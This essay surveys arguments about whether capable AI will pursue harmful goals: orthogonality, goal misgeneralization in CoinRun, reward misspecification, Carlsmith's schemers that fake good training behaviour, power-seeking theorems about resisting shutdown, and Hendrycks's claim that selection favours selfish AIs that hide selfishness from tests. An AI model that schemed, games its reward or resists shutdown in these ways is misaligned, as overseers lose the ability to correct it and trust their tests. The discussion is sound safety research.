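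Taylor also draws on logical induction, a mathematical model of reasoning with limited computing time. In this model, many programs bet on mathematical statements, and a theorem prover settles the bets. The model can end up giving almost any probability to statements that can be neither proved nor disproved, but its probabilities still become more consistent with one another over time. Taylor expects an advanced agent's values to behave in much the same way.

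The strength of the link between intelligence and values is still a guess. Taylor suggests that they are about 3 degrees apart, which would make them almost diagonal, but admits to not knowing exactly what that number measures. A reader of Taylor's essay suggested 60 degrees. *Orthogonality is Expensive* argues that a system able to serve any goal equally well would take an impractical amount of resources, so developers will give up some of that generality to make real systems better at particular things.

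Even if intelligence and values are linked, the link needn't make AI kinder. Taylor says obliqueness doesn't imply that superintelligent machines will be morally good, and thinks it is probably impossible to give one people's current values. This is less hopeful than Yudkowsky's view that people could build a nice AI if they knew how.

The philosopher Nick Land believes that the values of intelligent agents converge on intelligence itself. *Of Machines and Monkeys* quotes a passage in which he objects to the idea that values are "transcendent in relation to intelligence". Land thinks agents end up wanting the things Omohundro's drives aim at, such as self-preservation and resources, for their own sake and not just as means to some other goal.

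*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026) argues that if many self-improving agents compete for long enough, the ones that value intelligence for its own sake should win. An agent that wants paperclips is at a disadvantage because it has to keep its idea of a paperclip intact as its understanding of physics changes, and has to resist improvements that would weaken its interest in paperclips. An agent that wants more intelligence doesn't have to do either.

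One objection is that a paperclip maker would also pursue intelligence, for as long as that helps it to make paperclips later. Remembering what a paperclip is might take very little extra effort. The paperclip maker might also win so early that no rival is left to exploit its weakness. The essay accepts that this last possibility is the strongest objection, but answers that even a sole ruler would have to keep thinking hard to stay in power. One reader pointed out that ants are very successful without much intelligence, so competition might instead favour huge numbers of simple, fast-breeding programs.

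Even if Land is right, people have no special place in the outcome. The essay says a real superintelligence might be "utterly indifferent to whether we survive". A machine that wanted ever more intelligence would have the same use for hardware and energy as Bostrom's pi calculator, so it would have harmful values by the definition used here.

### Values learned from people

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, which Francis Heylighen of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel published in August 2026, offers a more hopeful version. It starts from the fact that no agent can examine every possible course of action. A chess game with 30 options at each of 60 turns has about 4 × 10^88 possible sequences, and there are 10^2000 possible 500-word answers from a vocabulary of 10,000 words. To act at all, an agent has to ignore nearly everything, and Heylighen argues that values let it do so by picking out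 what is relevant.

Evolution built up these values gradually in animals. A bitter taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a berry before the poison can kill it. The psychologist Donald Campbell called mechanisms like this, which do the job of natural selection in advance, "vicarious selectors". Humans have many of them, and no single score combines them all. Heylighen thinks a machine with only one overriding goal would have too many possibilities to consider. If it tried to list every obstacle to making paperclips, it would have to include termites, sunspots, software bugs and so on without end.

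Language models avoid this problem because they learn from human writing which continuations are plausible. Heylighen argues that they absorb people's values along with their knowledge. If someone asks a model to design a system that makes as many paperclips as possible, it will suggest machines and materials, and Heylighen puts the chance that it will propose human flesh as a raw material at zero.

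The argument shows that an intelligent agent needs some way to decide what is relevant, but not that it needs kind values. A Go program also faces far more sequences than it could examine, and it handles this by learning which moves tend to lead to wins. Its goal alone determines what it treats as relevant. Evolved values needn't be kind either. A wolf's values help it notice what is relevant without including the welfare of deer, and Heylighen himself writes that natural selection promotes selfishness.

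The hopeful part therefore depends on the claim that models learn good values from text. Heylighen expects far more published texts to condemn crimes than to contain plans for them. That seems right about most writing, but people also write thrillers, propaganda and instructions for fraud, and a model that predicts text well must be able to continue those too. Heylighen accepts that models can do harm by pleasing their users too much, for example by encouraging someone's delusions. Like Boudry and Friederich, he also sees a danger in AI agents that spread by copying themselves.

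A link between intelligence and values could therefore favour almost any values. Armstrong suggested to Häggström asking how many final goals a machine might settle on after thinking about its goals for as long as it liked. Under the orthogonality thesis there are a great many, and under the Tall Order there is usually just one. There could also be a moderate number, some good for people and some terrible. Designers would then have less choice than the orthogonality thesis implies, but would still have to make sure the machine started near a good one.

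### What would make a capable AI safe by default

*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that people who worry about AI confuse what is possible with what is likely. Their critics can make the same mistake, because even if intelligence can lead to kindness, it may not usually do so in machines.

A moral realist would have to establish all four premises, from moral truth to the protection of people, and also address whether a machine would become good before it could do a great deal of damage. Breaking into a power grid may take much less intelligence than settling ethics, which people have argued about for more than two thousand years.

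Müller and Cannon would have to show that no machine can plan around its off switch without also gaining a standard for rejecting its final goal. A single design that could plan this way but had no such standard would refute this. The human examples don't rule out such a design, because people have many goals and can use some to criticise others.

Bargaining would keep people safe only if they remained strong enough for an AI to need their trust and could tell a real change of goal from a fake one. The bargain would also have to cover people who have nothing to offer. Taylor and Land don't claim that their arguments make AI safe, and anyone using them to argue that would need a reason to think that values shift towards concern for people as intelligence grows.

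Heylighen would have to show that the values a model absorbs from human writing govern its actions as well as its answers, including during long tasks where nobody checks each step. Those values would also have to survive any later training that rewards the model for success. Whether they meet these conditions depends on which goals training tends to produce, which cannot be determined from the evolution of animals or the number of possible chess games.

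## 2019 to 2024: whether training picks bad goals because there are more of them

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) argued in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* that because training selects only on behaviour, it could produce a capable AI with a goal nobody chose.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" (Hubinger et al., 2019) distinguishes what a thing is for from what it aims at. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle because a designer chose a shape that would do so, but the cap itself has no aim. Many networks are like the cap. Others might learn to plan by comparing possible actions on some internal score and choosing the best. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimizer. Developers write the reward for training but not this internal score, which can be anything that led to good results in training.

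In one of their examples, every door in the training mazes is red, so an agent that aims for red things does as well as one that aims for doors. As with the cleaning robot and its camera, the difference appears only in a new setting, such as a maze with a blue door.

More informative training data may not solve this. In another of their examples, pressing a button turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and the reward arrives with the light. The delay shows that the reward comes from the lamp and not the button. But an agent that wants light and an agent that wants to press buttons will both press as often as they can, so training does not favour one over the other.

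Hubinger and colleagues gave several reasons to expect training to produce wrong goals. One was that if many possible goals lead to equally good performance on the training tasks, most of those goals will be wrong ones. Another was that a wrong goal may be easier to pursue. Evolution favours genes that spread, but a child who cared only about spreading genes would have to work out that a stubbed toe might slightly reduce its chance of reproducing twenty years later, while a child who dislikes pain needs much less thought to avoid the injury. This second argument depends on how easy a goal is to learn and use, while the first depends only on the number of goals. Researchers later disagreed about whether that number is any evidence that training will produce a wrong goal.

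### The right reward and the wrong goal

Langosco, Koch and colleagues were the first to demonstrate the problem experimentally, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They used CoinRun, a video game that generates new levels automatically, so that an agent can't succeed by memorising them. The agent starts on the left, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and earns points only by reaching a coin, which is worth 10. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall.

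The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still dealt with the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. It had kept its skill but was pursuing a goal that had matched the intended one only in training.

Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable to find out whether the agent was heading right or heading for the wall. The agent went straight through it all 114 times it got there. But the agent had been trained with a "critic", a part of the system that estimates how much reward lies ahead. The critic gave its highest estimates at the wall, whether or not a coin was there. The same training had therefore produced two different substitutes for the coin in one system, moving right and reaching the wall.

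Another experiment shows why counting goals can mislead. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. A goal based on colour and one based on shape fitted the training equally well, so counting them gives no reason to expect one over the other. The agent chose the yellow gem in 89% of 102 trials. Langosco and colleagues attribute such results to inductive bias, the tendency of a network and its training method to learn some patterns more readily than others that also fit the data.

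The CoinRun failure was easy to fix. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for the coin wherever it was. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reproduced the failure and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each training level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. In *CoinRun* (2023), a different kind of agent learned to go for the coin after practising, without any information about rewards, on levels where the coin had been moved.

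These fixes worked because the researchers already knew the coin's position was the problem. Developers of a general-purpose system would have to guess which features happen to occur together in its training, and a harmful goal might differ from the intended one only in situations they never thought of. CoinRun agents, however, were small networks that learned only from the game, so they are poor evidence about which goals a language model, which starts by learning from human writing, is likely to acquire.

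### The wrong reward and a more capable agent

The reward in CoinRun was correct. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied what happens when the reward is wrong and the agent becomes more capable. They trained agents on nine proxies in four simulations: road traffic, an epidemic, blood sugar control and the Atari game Riverraid. They scored the agents on a separate "true" reward that represented what the designers wanted. They made agents more capable mainly by using larger networks, with the largest between 100 and 10,000 times the size of the smallest.

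In one traffic simulation, the agent controlled a car joining a busy motorway. The designers wanted short journeys, but the proxy was the average speed of all the cars. Agents with small networks merged, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Agents with larger networks kept the car stopped on the slip road. This raised the average speed because the many cars on the motorway didn't have to slow down. But the average journey time also rose, because the stopped car never arrived.

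In five of the nine cases, more capable agents earned less true reward. In four of those five, the true reward fell suddenly once the network passed a certain size, so tests on smaller networks would have given little warning. Pan and colleagues tried to catch the bad agents automatically by comparing their behaviour with that of a smaller agent that people had checked. Every detector they tested did little better than chance on at least one of five tasks.

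In the other four cases, extra capability did not cause this damage. For example, one Riverraid proxy rewarded the agent for surviving longer and shooting less. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and passed more checkpoints, so their true score also rose.

The result also depends on what the researchers counted as the true reward. In the epidemic simulation, the larger network imposed restrictions earlier and kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. It scored worse because the true reward included the political damage from imposing restrictions before people could see the need for them. In the blood sugar simulation, larger networks reduced the patient's health risk but used more insulin, and the true reward was based on the patient's costs. Some people would prefer the larger networks' results in both cases. The study shows that greater capability can widen the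 gap between a proxy and a stated aim, but it found this in five of nine cases that researchers designed for the purpose, so it can't establish how often this happens elsewhere.

In most of the cases, the proxy and the true reward were positively correlated, even where the more capable agents did worse. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes how training on an imperfect proxy can amplify its errors. It writes the reward as

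r = αq + (1 − α)s

where q is how acceptable an answer really is, s is some irrelevant feature that the reward also favours, and α is the weight on acceptability. Suppose that α is 0.5 and that a chatbot gives careful answers 90% of the time and flattering ones 10% of the time. Careful answers have a q of 0.8 and an s of 0.2, so their reward is 0.5. Flattering answers have a q of 0.4 and an s of 0.9, so their reward is 0.65.

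Training of this kind multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(r/λ), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. A smaller λ means stronger optimisation. Before training, average acceptability is 0.76. With λ at 0.15, flattering answers rise to 23% and average acceptability falls to 0.71. With λ at 0.05, the figures are 69% and 0.52. The reward is equally wrong in both cases, so the greater damage comes from the stronger optimisation.

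These agents did what the reward encouraged, and the more capable ones did it more thoroughly. None of them needed a hidden goal to do harm. A developer who noticed the harm could correct the reward and train again.

### Goals that would pass every test

Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) considered "schemers", AIs that perform well in training because they expect this to give them, or other AIs, more power later. A better reward might not fix a schemer. Moving the coin reveals when a CoinRun agent has learned the wrong goal, but a schemer would fetch the coin wherever it was, for as long as it expected this to help it or other AIs gain power.

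According to the counting argument, training is likely to produce schemers because so many goals could motivate scheming. Suppose developers reward an AI for collecting gold coins in training. To do well, an AI that isn't scheming needs a fairly specific goal, such as getting gold coins, something closely tied to them, or the reward itself. A schemer could want as many paperclips as possible over the whole future, or staples, happiness, or almost anything else that more power would help it get. If far more of the goals that lead to high reward belong to schemers, and training is equally likely to produce any of those goals, it will probably produce a schemer.

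This works only if the AI understands that it is in training, cares about what happens after the session ends, and has good reason to play along. Carlsmith doubts that playing along would always serve the AI's goal. Training might keep changing that goal even while the AI performs well, so the AI would be helping to empower a later version of itself that wants something else.

Carlsmith also doubts the last step of the argument. Almost no arrangement of car parts is a car, yet factories build cars because they don't arrange the parts at random. Or suppose a city has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, and Bob is going out to dinner. Someone who knows nothing about Bob's tastes might guess that he will eat Chinese food, but if he prefers Mexican food, he can go to a Mexican restaurant.

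Training might avoid bad goals even if they vastly outnumber the others. If there were 2^100 schemer goals for every non-schemer goal, or about 10^30 to 1, 100 training steps that each halved the schemers' advantage would cancel it. A large training run may have more than a million steps. But the steps would have to favour non-schemers, and a schemer that performs equally well earns the same reward. Carlsmith mainly hopes that schemers would perform slightly worse, since they have to spend effort working out when to play along and when to act. Training would also penalise goals that led an AI to sacrifice immediate reward, at least until the AI understood its situation well enough to hide them.

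Carlsmith therefore relies on a looser version, the "hazy" counting argument. He argues that scheming should be taken seriously because there seem to be many ways for an AI to end up scheming, and nobody has given a strong reason to think that training avoids them all. His gut estimate was a probability of about 25% that an AI would be scheming if it had clear goals, understood its situation and was somewhat better than humans, and if developers had trained it with 2023 methods on long real-world tasks.

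### How many goals favour staying on

Carlsmith's argument assumes that power would help with a very wide range of goals. Omohundro and Bostrom had argued this informally. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a version of it in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*.

Suppose a robot can either let people switch it off permanently or stay on and settle permanently in the kitchen, the garden or the garage. Its goal assigns a reward to each of these four end states and to nothing else. If the four rewards are independent random draws from the same continuous distribution, each state is equally likely to have the highest reward. Being off is therefore best 1/4 of the time, and staying on is best 3/4 of the time.

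The theorem doesn't require rewards to be drawn at random. Any four different rewards, such as 1, 2, 3 and 4, can be assigned to the four states in 24 ways. Six of these give the off state the highest reward, and the other 18 make staying on the better choice. Turner and colleagues proved more generally that if the end states one choice leads to include a copy of the set another choice leads to, then whatever the rewards are, at least as many rearrangements of them favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, dying leads to a single game-over state, while surviving keeps thousands of possibilities open. Most ways of assigning rewards therefore favour staying alive, including ones unrelated to the game's usual points.

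The shutdown result rests on several assumptions:

- The world has a finite number of states, and the agent always knows which one it is in.
- The agent makes the best possible choice for its goal every time.
- The agent cares about its average reward over an unlimited future. An agent that cared only about the next moment would compare one off state with one on state, so with random rewards it would be equally likely to choose either.
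- Every rearrangement of the rewards counts equally.

The last assumption matters most for predictions about real AI systems, because developers don't shuffle rewards at random. If 90% of developers gave the off state the highest reward, 90% of their robots would do best to let people switch them off, even though only 6 of the 24 arrangements have this effect. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some arrangements may be more likely than others and that designers usually try to specify a good reward. They add that it may still be hard to find a reward that doesn't encourage an agent to seek power in harmful ways.

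Later work relaxed the assumption that agents choose perfectly. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the result to many other ways of making decisions, including any that depend only on the expected value of outcomes. But *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applies the theory to trained AI systems only to the extent that they optimise the reward they were trained on. The CoinRun agent didn't optimise that reward once the coin had moved.

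Gallow's calculations found only a bias towards keeping options open. This casts doubt on a different step, the inference from what helps with many goals to what an agent will probably do, because an agent can be biased towards a choice and still probably not make it. Suppose the robot has four choices, one leading to two end states and the others to one each. If the end states have independent random rewards, the choice with two end states is best 2/5 of the time. That is twice as often as any other choice, but the robot will still choose something else 3/5 of the time.

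### Whether the count proves too much

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Nora Belrose and Quentin Pope argued that the same kind of count would lead people to expect trained neural networks to fail on almost anything they hadn't seen before. A network that has learned its training examples could still give any answers to new questions, and far more patterns of answers are wrong than right.

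They illustrate this with a network that learned to add pairs of four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs (counting smaller numbers with leading zeros) and 19,999 possible sums. The number of ways to assign a sum to every pair while getting all 992 examples right has more than 430 million digits. Only a tiny fraction of these would get even half of the other pairs right, but the network learned to solve new problems.

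Belrose and Pope cite an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues showing that networks can represent the bad patterns. By rewarding mistakes on other examples, Goldstein's team produced networks that got nearly all their training examples right but did no better than chance on new ones. These bad networks were often close, in their internal numbers, to the good ones that ordinary training finds, yet ordinary training ended with a network that got 98.5% of new examples right.

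Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, the rule of treating all outcomes as equally likely unless there is a reason not to. The rule works for dice because manufacturers make them so that each face is equally likely to come up. In other cases, the answer depends on how people divide up the outcomes. Someone could divide AI systems into schemers and non-schemers and give each a probability of 50%, or list every possible goal and conclude that a schemer is almost certain. Belrose and Pope think the hazy version of the argument has the same fault, and they put the chance of scheming arising spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

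They also question whether an AI has a goal that exists apart from its behaviour. A frog that snaps at flies also snaps at small black dots, and they don't think there is a further fact about which of the two it is really after. On this view, training only has to produce the right behaviour in the situations an AI is likely to meet. Belrose later explained that this wasn't meant to deny that some AI systems will have goals in an ordinary sense. The distinction can still matter, as the CoinRun agent shows, because agents that behave alike in training can head for different places when the coin moves.

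In the discussion of the essay, Hubinger and others replied that Belrose and Pope should have counted the ways of building a network that produces each pattern of answers, rather than the patterns themselves. Simple patterns can be produced in more ways. Suppose a program is 10 binary digits long. If a simple rule needs only 4 of them, the other 6 can take any values, so 64 different programs follow the rule. If a complicated rule needs 9 digits, only 2 programs follow it. Adding numbers is much simpler than giving millions of arbitrary answers, so this count correctly predicts that the network will learn to add.

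The corrected count might still favour bad goals. One participant argued that the simplest goal would almost certainly be something nobody wants, such as making everything black, and that an AI with such a goal could do well in training by scheming. But scheming takes extra calculation, which training might penalise even if the goal is simple. Also, nobody has shown that the length of a program is a good guide to what is simple for a network, and Belrose would be "shocked" if it were.

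Another participant asked what counting adds once people weight goals by simplicity. Any one lottery ticket will probably lose because most tickets lose and every ticket has the same chance. Most guesses about a coin's bias are also wrong, but after 600 heads in 1,000 flips, we can be confident that the chance of heads is close to 60%. The same participant cited CoinRun, where a vast number of strange goals would fit training levels with 2% of the coins in random places, yet the agent learned to go for the coin. A defender of counting answered that such simple agents were far from being able to scheme, so their success is weak evidence about AI systems that could.

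The addition example refutes the strict counting argument, which treats all the possibilities as equally likely, but it doesn't show that training disfavours schemers. A schemer could add new numbers correctly and carry out new tasks well, since it would have to do so to hide its goal. Networks can also generalise from bad examples as readily as from good ones. In emergent misalignment, for example, training on a narrow bad behaviour leads to broad bad behaviour. The success of ordinary training is therefore better evidence about skill than about goals, and 0.1% seems too confident a conclusion to draw from it.

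### What a count leaves out

*Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) sets out the general form of these arguments: if there are many more Xs than Ys, an X is much more likely unless there is a strong reason to expect Ys. The dispute is mostly about whether there is such a reason. Training exists to make some outcomes more likely than others, so it can provide a strong reason to expect either Xs or Ys.

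Predicting whether training will produce a bad goal requires the probability that training will reach each goal, not just a count of the goals. Suppose there are 1,000 bad goals and one intended goal. If training has a 0.01% chance of reaching each bad goal, the total chance of a bad goal is 10%. Raising the chance for each bad goal to 0.09% makes the total 90%, although the number of goals is the same.

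Researchers can estimate the measure for a simple agent by training many CoinRun agents from different random starting points, moving the coin and recording where each agent goes. The result applies only to that kind of network and training, and placing 2% of the coins at random during training is enough to change it. The method would not work for schemers, because a schemer that recognised the test would go for the coin whatever its real goal. To estimate how often training produces schemers, researchers would need to identify a network's goals from its internal workings or find tests that a schemer couldn't recognise.

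## 2023 to 2026: the argument that competition will breed selfish AI

The AI systems that are most common in twenty years will depend both on what training produces and on which systems companies, customers and armies decide to keep and copy. Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in 2023 that this process of keeping and copying is a kind of natural selection and will favour selfish systems. He expects that even if some developers succeed in building AIs that care about people, less caring AIs from other developers will outcompete them.

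The argument needs two claims: that natural selection will shape AI development, and that natural selection usually favours selfishness.

### Lewontin's three conditions

In 1970 the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for natural selection. Individuals must differ, later individuals must tend to resemble earlier ones, and the differences must affect how many copies or successors each individual leaves. Like the Price equation, these conditions don't require genes, so they can apply to web browsers or languages as well as animals.

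Hendrycks argues that AI development meets all three conditions for natural selection. Companies sell many different models, and a bank and an army will adapt them in different ways. Developers base new versions on old ones, and even when they train a model from scratch, they reuse designs, data and methods that worked before. Customers adopt some models more than others, and rival companies imitate the popular ones.

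Selection can be weak even when the conditions for it are met. Hendrycks accepts that its strength depends on how quickly AIs change, how many different ones there are, and how hard their makers compete. He thinks change could become extremely fast once AIs modify their own code. At one generation a minute, AIs would go through more than half a million generations in a year, as many as humans go through in about 13 million years.

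### Why weaker constraints might win

Hendrycks imagines companies giving AI agents open-ended jobs, such as planning a marketing campaign, along with limits on what they may do. Some companies tell their agents never to break the law. Others tell them not to get caught, or to break the law only if the profit exceeds the fine. An agent with a weaker rule may obey the law nearly all the time, but it has every option that a strictly law-abiding agent has, and a few more.

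Suppose a law-abiding agent earns 100 a month and passes up one chance each month to earn another 20 illegally. A flexible agent breaks the law only when it expects to profit. If there is a 10% risk of a fine of 100, breaking the law gains 20 − 10 = 10 on average, so the flexible agent earns an average of 110. If the fine is 300, breaking the law loses 10 on average, so the flexible agent obeys the law and earns 100. As long as it judges the risks correctly, it earns at least as much on average as the law-abiding agent. If companies copy whichever agents earn most, flexible agents will spread wherever some crimes are profitable.

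This assumes that the people an agent deals with can't see its extra options or don't mind them. In Miller and colleagues' example, Alice would deal only with an AI that had bound itself to keep its promises. If customers could check that the law-abiding agent was unable to cheat them, and this brought in an extra 15 a month, that agent would earn 115 and beat its flexible rival.

Other traits could help an AI to spread. A company can easily replace an AI that does one self-contained task, but may hesitate to switch off one that runs its accounts, deliveries and payroll. An AI that says "please don't turn me off!" might persuade some people to keep it running, whether or not it feels anything.

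An AI can be selfish in Hendrycks's sense without wanting to survive, because Hendrycks defines selfishness by a behaviour's effects. Male lions, for example, often kill cubs fathered by rivals, which makes the mothers ready to mate sooner. A gene for sparing the cubs would leave fewer copies of itself, so the killing continues without any lion understanding why. Hendrycks also calls an AI selfish if it helps other AIs but not people.

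This broad definition makes his conclusion easier to establish but less alarming, because a catastrophe would require AIs that keep harming people after people try to stop them.

Hendrycks argues that selfish AI could lead to catastrophe because people would gradually hand control to it. A company that checks its AI's work for a year and finds nothing to correct will be tempted to save money by checking less. Later it may give the AI access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. Rivals that keep their human managers fall behind, so they give their AI the same powers.

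War could have a similar effect. Hendrycks imagines leaders who believe that their side will certainly lose without autonomous weapons, but that the weapons have a 10% chance of escaping control. The leaders might accept that risk. If both sides accepted it and the risks were independent, there would be a 19% chance that at least one side lost control of its weapons.

### Why cooperation might leave people out

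Natural selection also produces organisms that help others, so Hendrycks has to explain why the conditions that favour helping would not protect people. He expects AIs to cooperate mostly with one another.

Reciprocity works only if each side has something to offer. Hendrycks points out that people rarely cooperate with ravens because they have little to gain from it. AIs about as capable as humans might benefit from working with people, but far more capable ones might not. An AI might still need a good reputation among other AIs, but that reputation might not depend on how it treated people.

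Kin selection would favour AIs helping each other over helping people. People and AIs have a relatedness of effectively 0, so under Hamilton's rule selection would not favour AIs helping people, however large the benefit to people. Hendrycks states the rule's inequality the wrong way round, but his conclusion doesn't depend on the error. Two copies of the same AI have a relatedness of 1, so selection would favour one copy helping the other whenever the help benefits the recipient more than it harms the helper.

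Groups whose members cooperate can also outcompete groups whose members exploit each other. But a mixed group of people and AIs would have an advantage over a group of AIs only if the people contributed something. Cooperative groups can also be vicious to outsiders, as chimpanzees are when they help their own troop and attack others.

Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund found that extortion does much better between separate populations than within a single one, which gives Hendrycks's argument some further support. People and AIs are separate in this sense, so an AI could exploit people without its copies having to exploit each other.

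These arguments are strongest for a time when AIs no longer need anything from people. Today, people own the computers and decide which models run on them, so a model spreads by attracting users and buyers. The traits that spread therefore depend on what those people want.

### Cowen's demand for a model

The economist Tyler Cowen discussed this point in an April 2023 Marginal Revolution post, *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* Hendrycks put the probability of doom above 80%, and Cowen didn't see how verbal arguments could support such an extreme conclusion. Biologists and economists have many formal models of competition, and Cowen asked for one with two features that Hendrycks had largely left out.

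People copy and recommend AIs that please them, as they did when they preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5. Some buyers may want a ruthless AI, but Cowen doesn't look for ruthlessness in a research assistant and doubts that most employers do. How much ruthlessness people would select for probably depends on the job.

The other is that people can offer AIs contracts. Economists study how an employer who can't always watch a worker can encourage effort by tying pay to results. According to Cowen, if an AI doesn't mind risk, its employer might do as well as an employer who could observe everything. If the AI dislikes risk, it will do less work than is ideal, but usually still a fair amount. If it does no work, people may stop investing in AIs of that kind.

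Both features would make the argument more realistic, but neither guarantees a good result. A contract works only if the AI wants something that people can withhold, and an AI powerful enough to take what it wants wouldn't need to work for pay. Paying for results also brings back the problem of proxies, and people may be pleased by an AI that tells them what they want to hear. Hendrycks notes that trainers who try to reward true answers end up rewarding answers they believe to be true.

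### Domestication

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but argue that the conditions cover processes with very different results. They use a framework by the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who treats Darwinian evolution as a matter of degree. Populations differ, for example, in how accurately individuals copy themselves, how much success depends on an individual's own traits, and whether small changes usually have small effects. An empire can grow at its neighbours' expense without having any clear offspring, and most computer viruses spread without mutating.

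AI development differs from typical animal evolution in several ways. Animals inherit their genes from one or two parents, while AI companies borrow ideas from all their rivals. Engineers can also replace a whole design at once. Most importantly, people choose what to change and which results to keep, and they have some idea of what a change will do.

Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of using "natural selection" in two senses. He uses Lewontin's broad sense to show that AI is subject to natural selection, but the evidence that natural selection produces selfishness comes mostly from wild animals, whose breeding nobody controls.

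Dogs meet Lewontin's conditions too, but people control their breeding. A dog that attacks someone may be put down or kept from having puppies, so most breeds have become meek and obedient. Some breeders select for aggression instead, and an army might do the same with AI weapons. Boudry and Friederich therefore warn that "domesticated" means only that people control reproduction, not that the result is safe.

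Hendrycks had already answered a version of this objection in an appendix. He argued that competition limits what people can choose, because a company that picks a safer but less competitive AI may lose to one that doesn't. On this view, nearly all commercial AI development is natural selection, even though people make every decision.

But competition can also reward safety. Boudry and Friederich point out that flying became much safer while airlines competed for passengers. Investigators examined every accident, regulators raised standards, and passengers avoided airlines they didn't trust. The 1988 Lockerbie bombing exposed security failures at Pan Am, which led to costly settlements that helped bankrupt the airline. Nuclear power also became safer, although critics had predicted that competition would erode its standards.

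Neither comparison is very close. Engineers know the main ways a reactor can fail, while a general-purpose AI could fail in ways nobody has thought of, and its makers don't fully understand how it works. Boudry and Friederich concede that this makes AI harder to regulate, but deny that it makes selection blind, since breeders chose their plants and animals for centuries without knowing about DNA. However, those breeders did sometimes produce poisonous potatoes by accident.

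A more serious difference is that AI can harm people other than the customer who chose it. Airline passengers have an excellent reason to demand safe planes, because they could be hurt in a crash. A company whose AI cheats regulators or ruins a competitor may gain from it while other people are harmed. Consumer choice won't remove that kind of selfishness unless the law penalises the company for the harm.

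In a popular version of the argument, Boudry extends it to governments, saying that even a hostile state wouldn't want weapons that might turn on their makers. That is a good reason to think governments won't deliberately breed for such behaviour, but Hendrycks's war example shows that they might accept some risk of it.

### If AIs reproduced without people

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about one case, in which AIs copy themselves without supervision, vary, and compete for computing time and money. Nobody would be selecting for obedience, so the AIs that remained after many generations might well seek dominance and resist being switched off. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos imagined an extreme version, in which an army walls off a factory and lets millions of robots fight over the machines that make new robots.

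They doubt that blind selection would last even then, because superintelligent AIs would probably plan their own successors. This makes a Darwinian outcome less likely, but it doesn't protect people if the AIs plan successors to serve goals that people don't share.

The dispute since then has mostly been about how close such a situation is. In 2026, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry warned that current trends might soon produce AIs capable of Darwinian evolution, in a paper summarised in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*. One reason for their concern, according to a statement from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, a Hungarian institute, is that AIs could pass on what they had learned and improve themselves by design, without waiting for useful random mutations. The team wants centralised and complete human control over AI reproduction.

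In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry replies that many of their examples are still domestication. Developers repeatedly vary and select instructions or whole models, but people set the tests and control reproduction at each stage. Müller and colleagues answer with the precautionary principle, which holds that uncertainty about a serious or irreversible threat is no reason to delay cost-effective measures against it. Rana and Singh suggest assessing how easily an AI could evolve, considering both the model and the whole system around it.

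### Docility and the appearance of docility

People control which AIs are reproduced, but they can select only for what they can detect. Volkswagen fitted some of its cars with software that reduced emissions during official tests and let them rise on the road. Regulators meant to reward cleaner cars but rewarded cars that passed the test. Hendrycks thinks an AI that could recognise a test might likewise behave better during the test than outside it.

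He compares this with human societies, which have punished aggression and deceit for thousands of generations without eliminating them. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm explains that people with such tendencies usually restrain themselves when they might be punished, but still pass the tendencies on to their children.

Hidden selfishness would spread only if it increased copying by enough to make up for the models that tests remove. Suppose there are 900 docile models, 90 openly selfish ones and 10 that hide their selfishness. Tests remove all of the openly selfish models and 20% of the hidden ones. Customers then make 1.1 copies of each remaining hidden model for every copy of a docile one, because it gets better results by quietly cutting corners. That leaves 8.8 hidden models for every 900 docile ones. All the remaining selfishness is hidden, but there is less of it than before, and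 it will keep declining if these rates hold, because 0.8 × 1.1 is less than 1.

If the tests catch only 5% of the hidden models, the ratio of hidden to docile models grows by a factor of 0.95 × 1.1 = 1.045 each generation. The hidden models outnumber the docile ones by the 103rd generation. Developers would have about a century to improve their tests if each generation took a year, but a little over four days if it took an hour.

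Hidden selfishness will spread only if it leads to more extra copies than the tests remove, so passing the tests is not enough. If docile models please customers just as well, even a weak test will gradually make models that hide their selfishness rarer.

Boudry and Friederich also object that it is close to circular to use deception to explain how selfishness evolves, because an AI would hide selfish aims only if it already had them. A truly Darwinian explanation would need selfishness to build up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it. Boudry and Friederich know of no compelling reason to expect this.

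The objection works against the claim that selection creates hidden selfishness from nothing. But training on a flawed score could produce the first selfish models, and selection would then only have to spread them. Some deception doesn't require selfish aims. A chatbot may flatter people because they rated flattering answers highly. In the simulations in *Evolving Deception* (2026), competing agents became more deceptive over time even where honesty could have worked.

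TechRadar's *Experts warn 'evolving AI is like an invasive species'* reports a stronger claim from the study of evolvable AI, that any imperfect control over reproduction will select for AIs that escape it, much as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. The comparison fits AIs that copy themselves, since resistant bacteria also multiply without anyone's help. It fits commercial models less well, because a model that evades a test still spreads only if people choose it.

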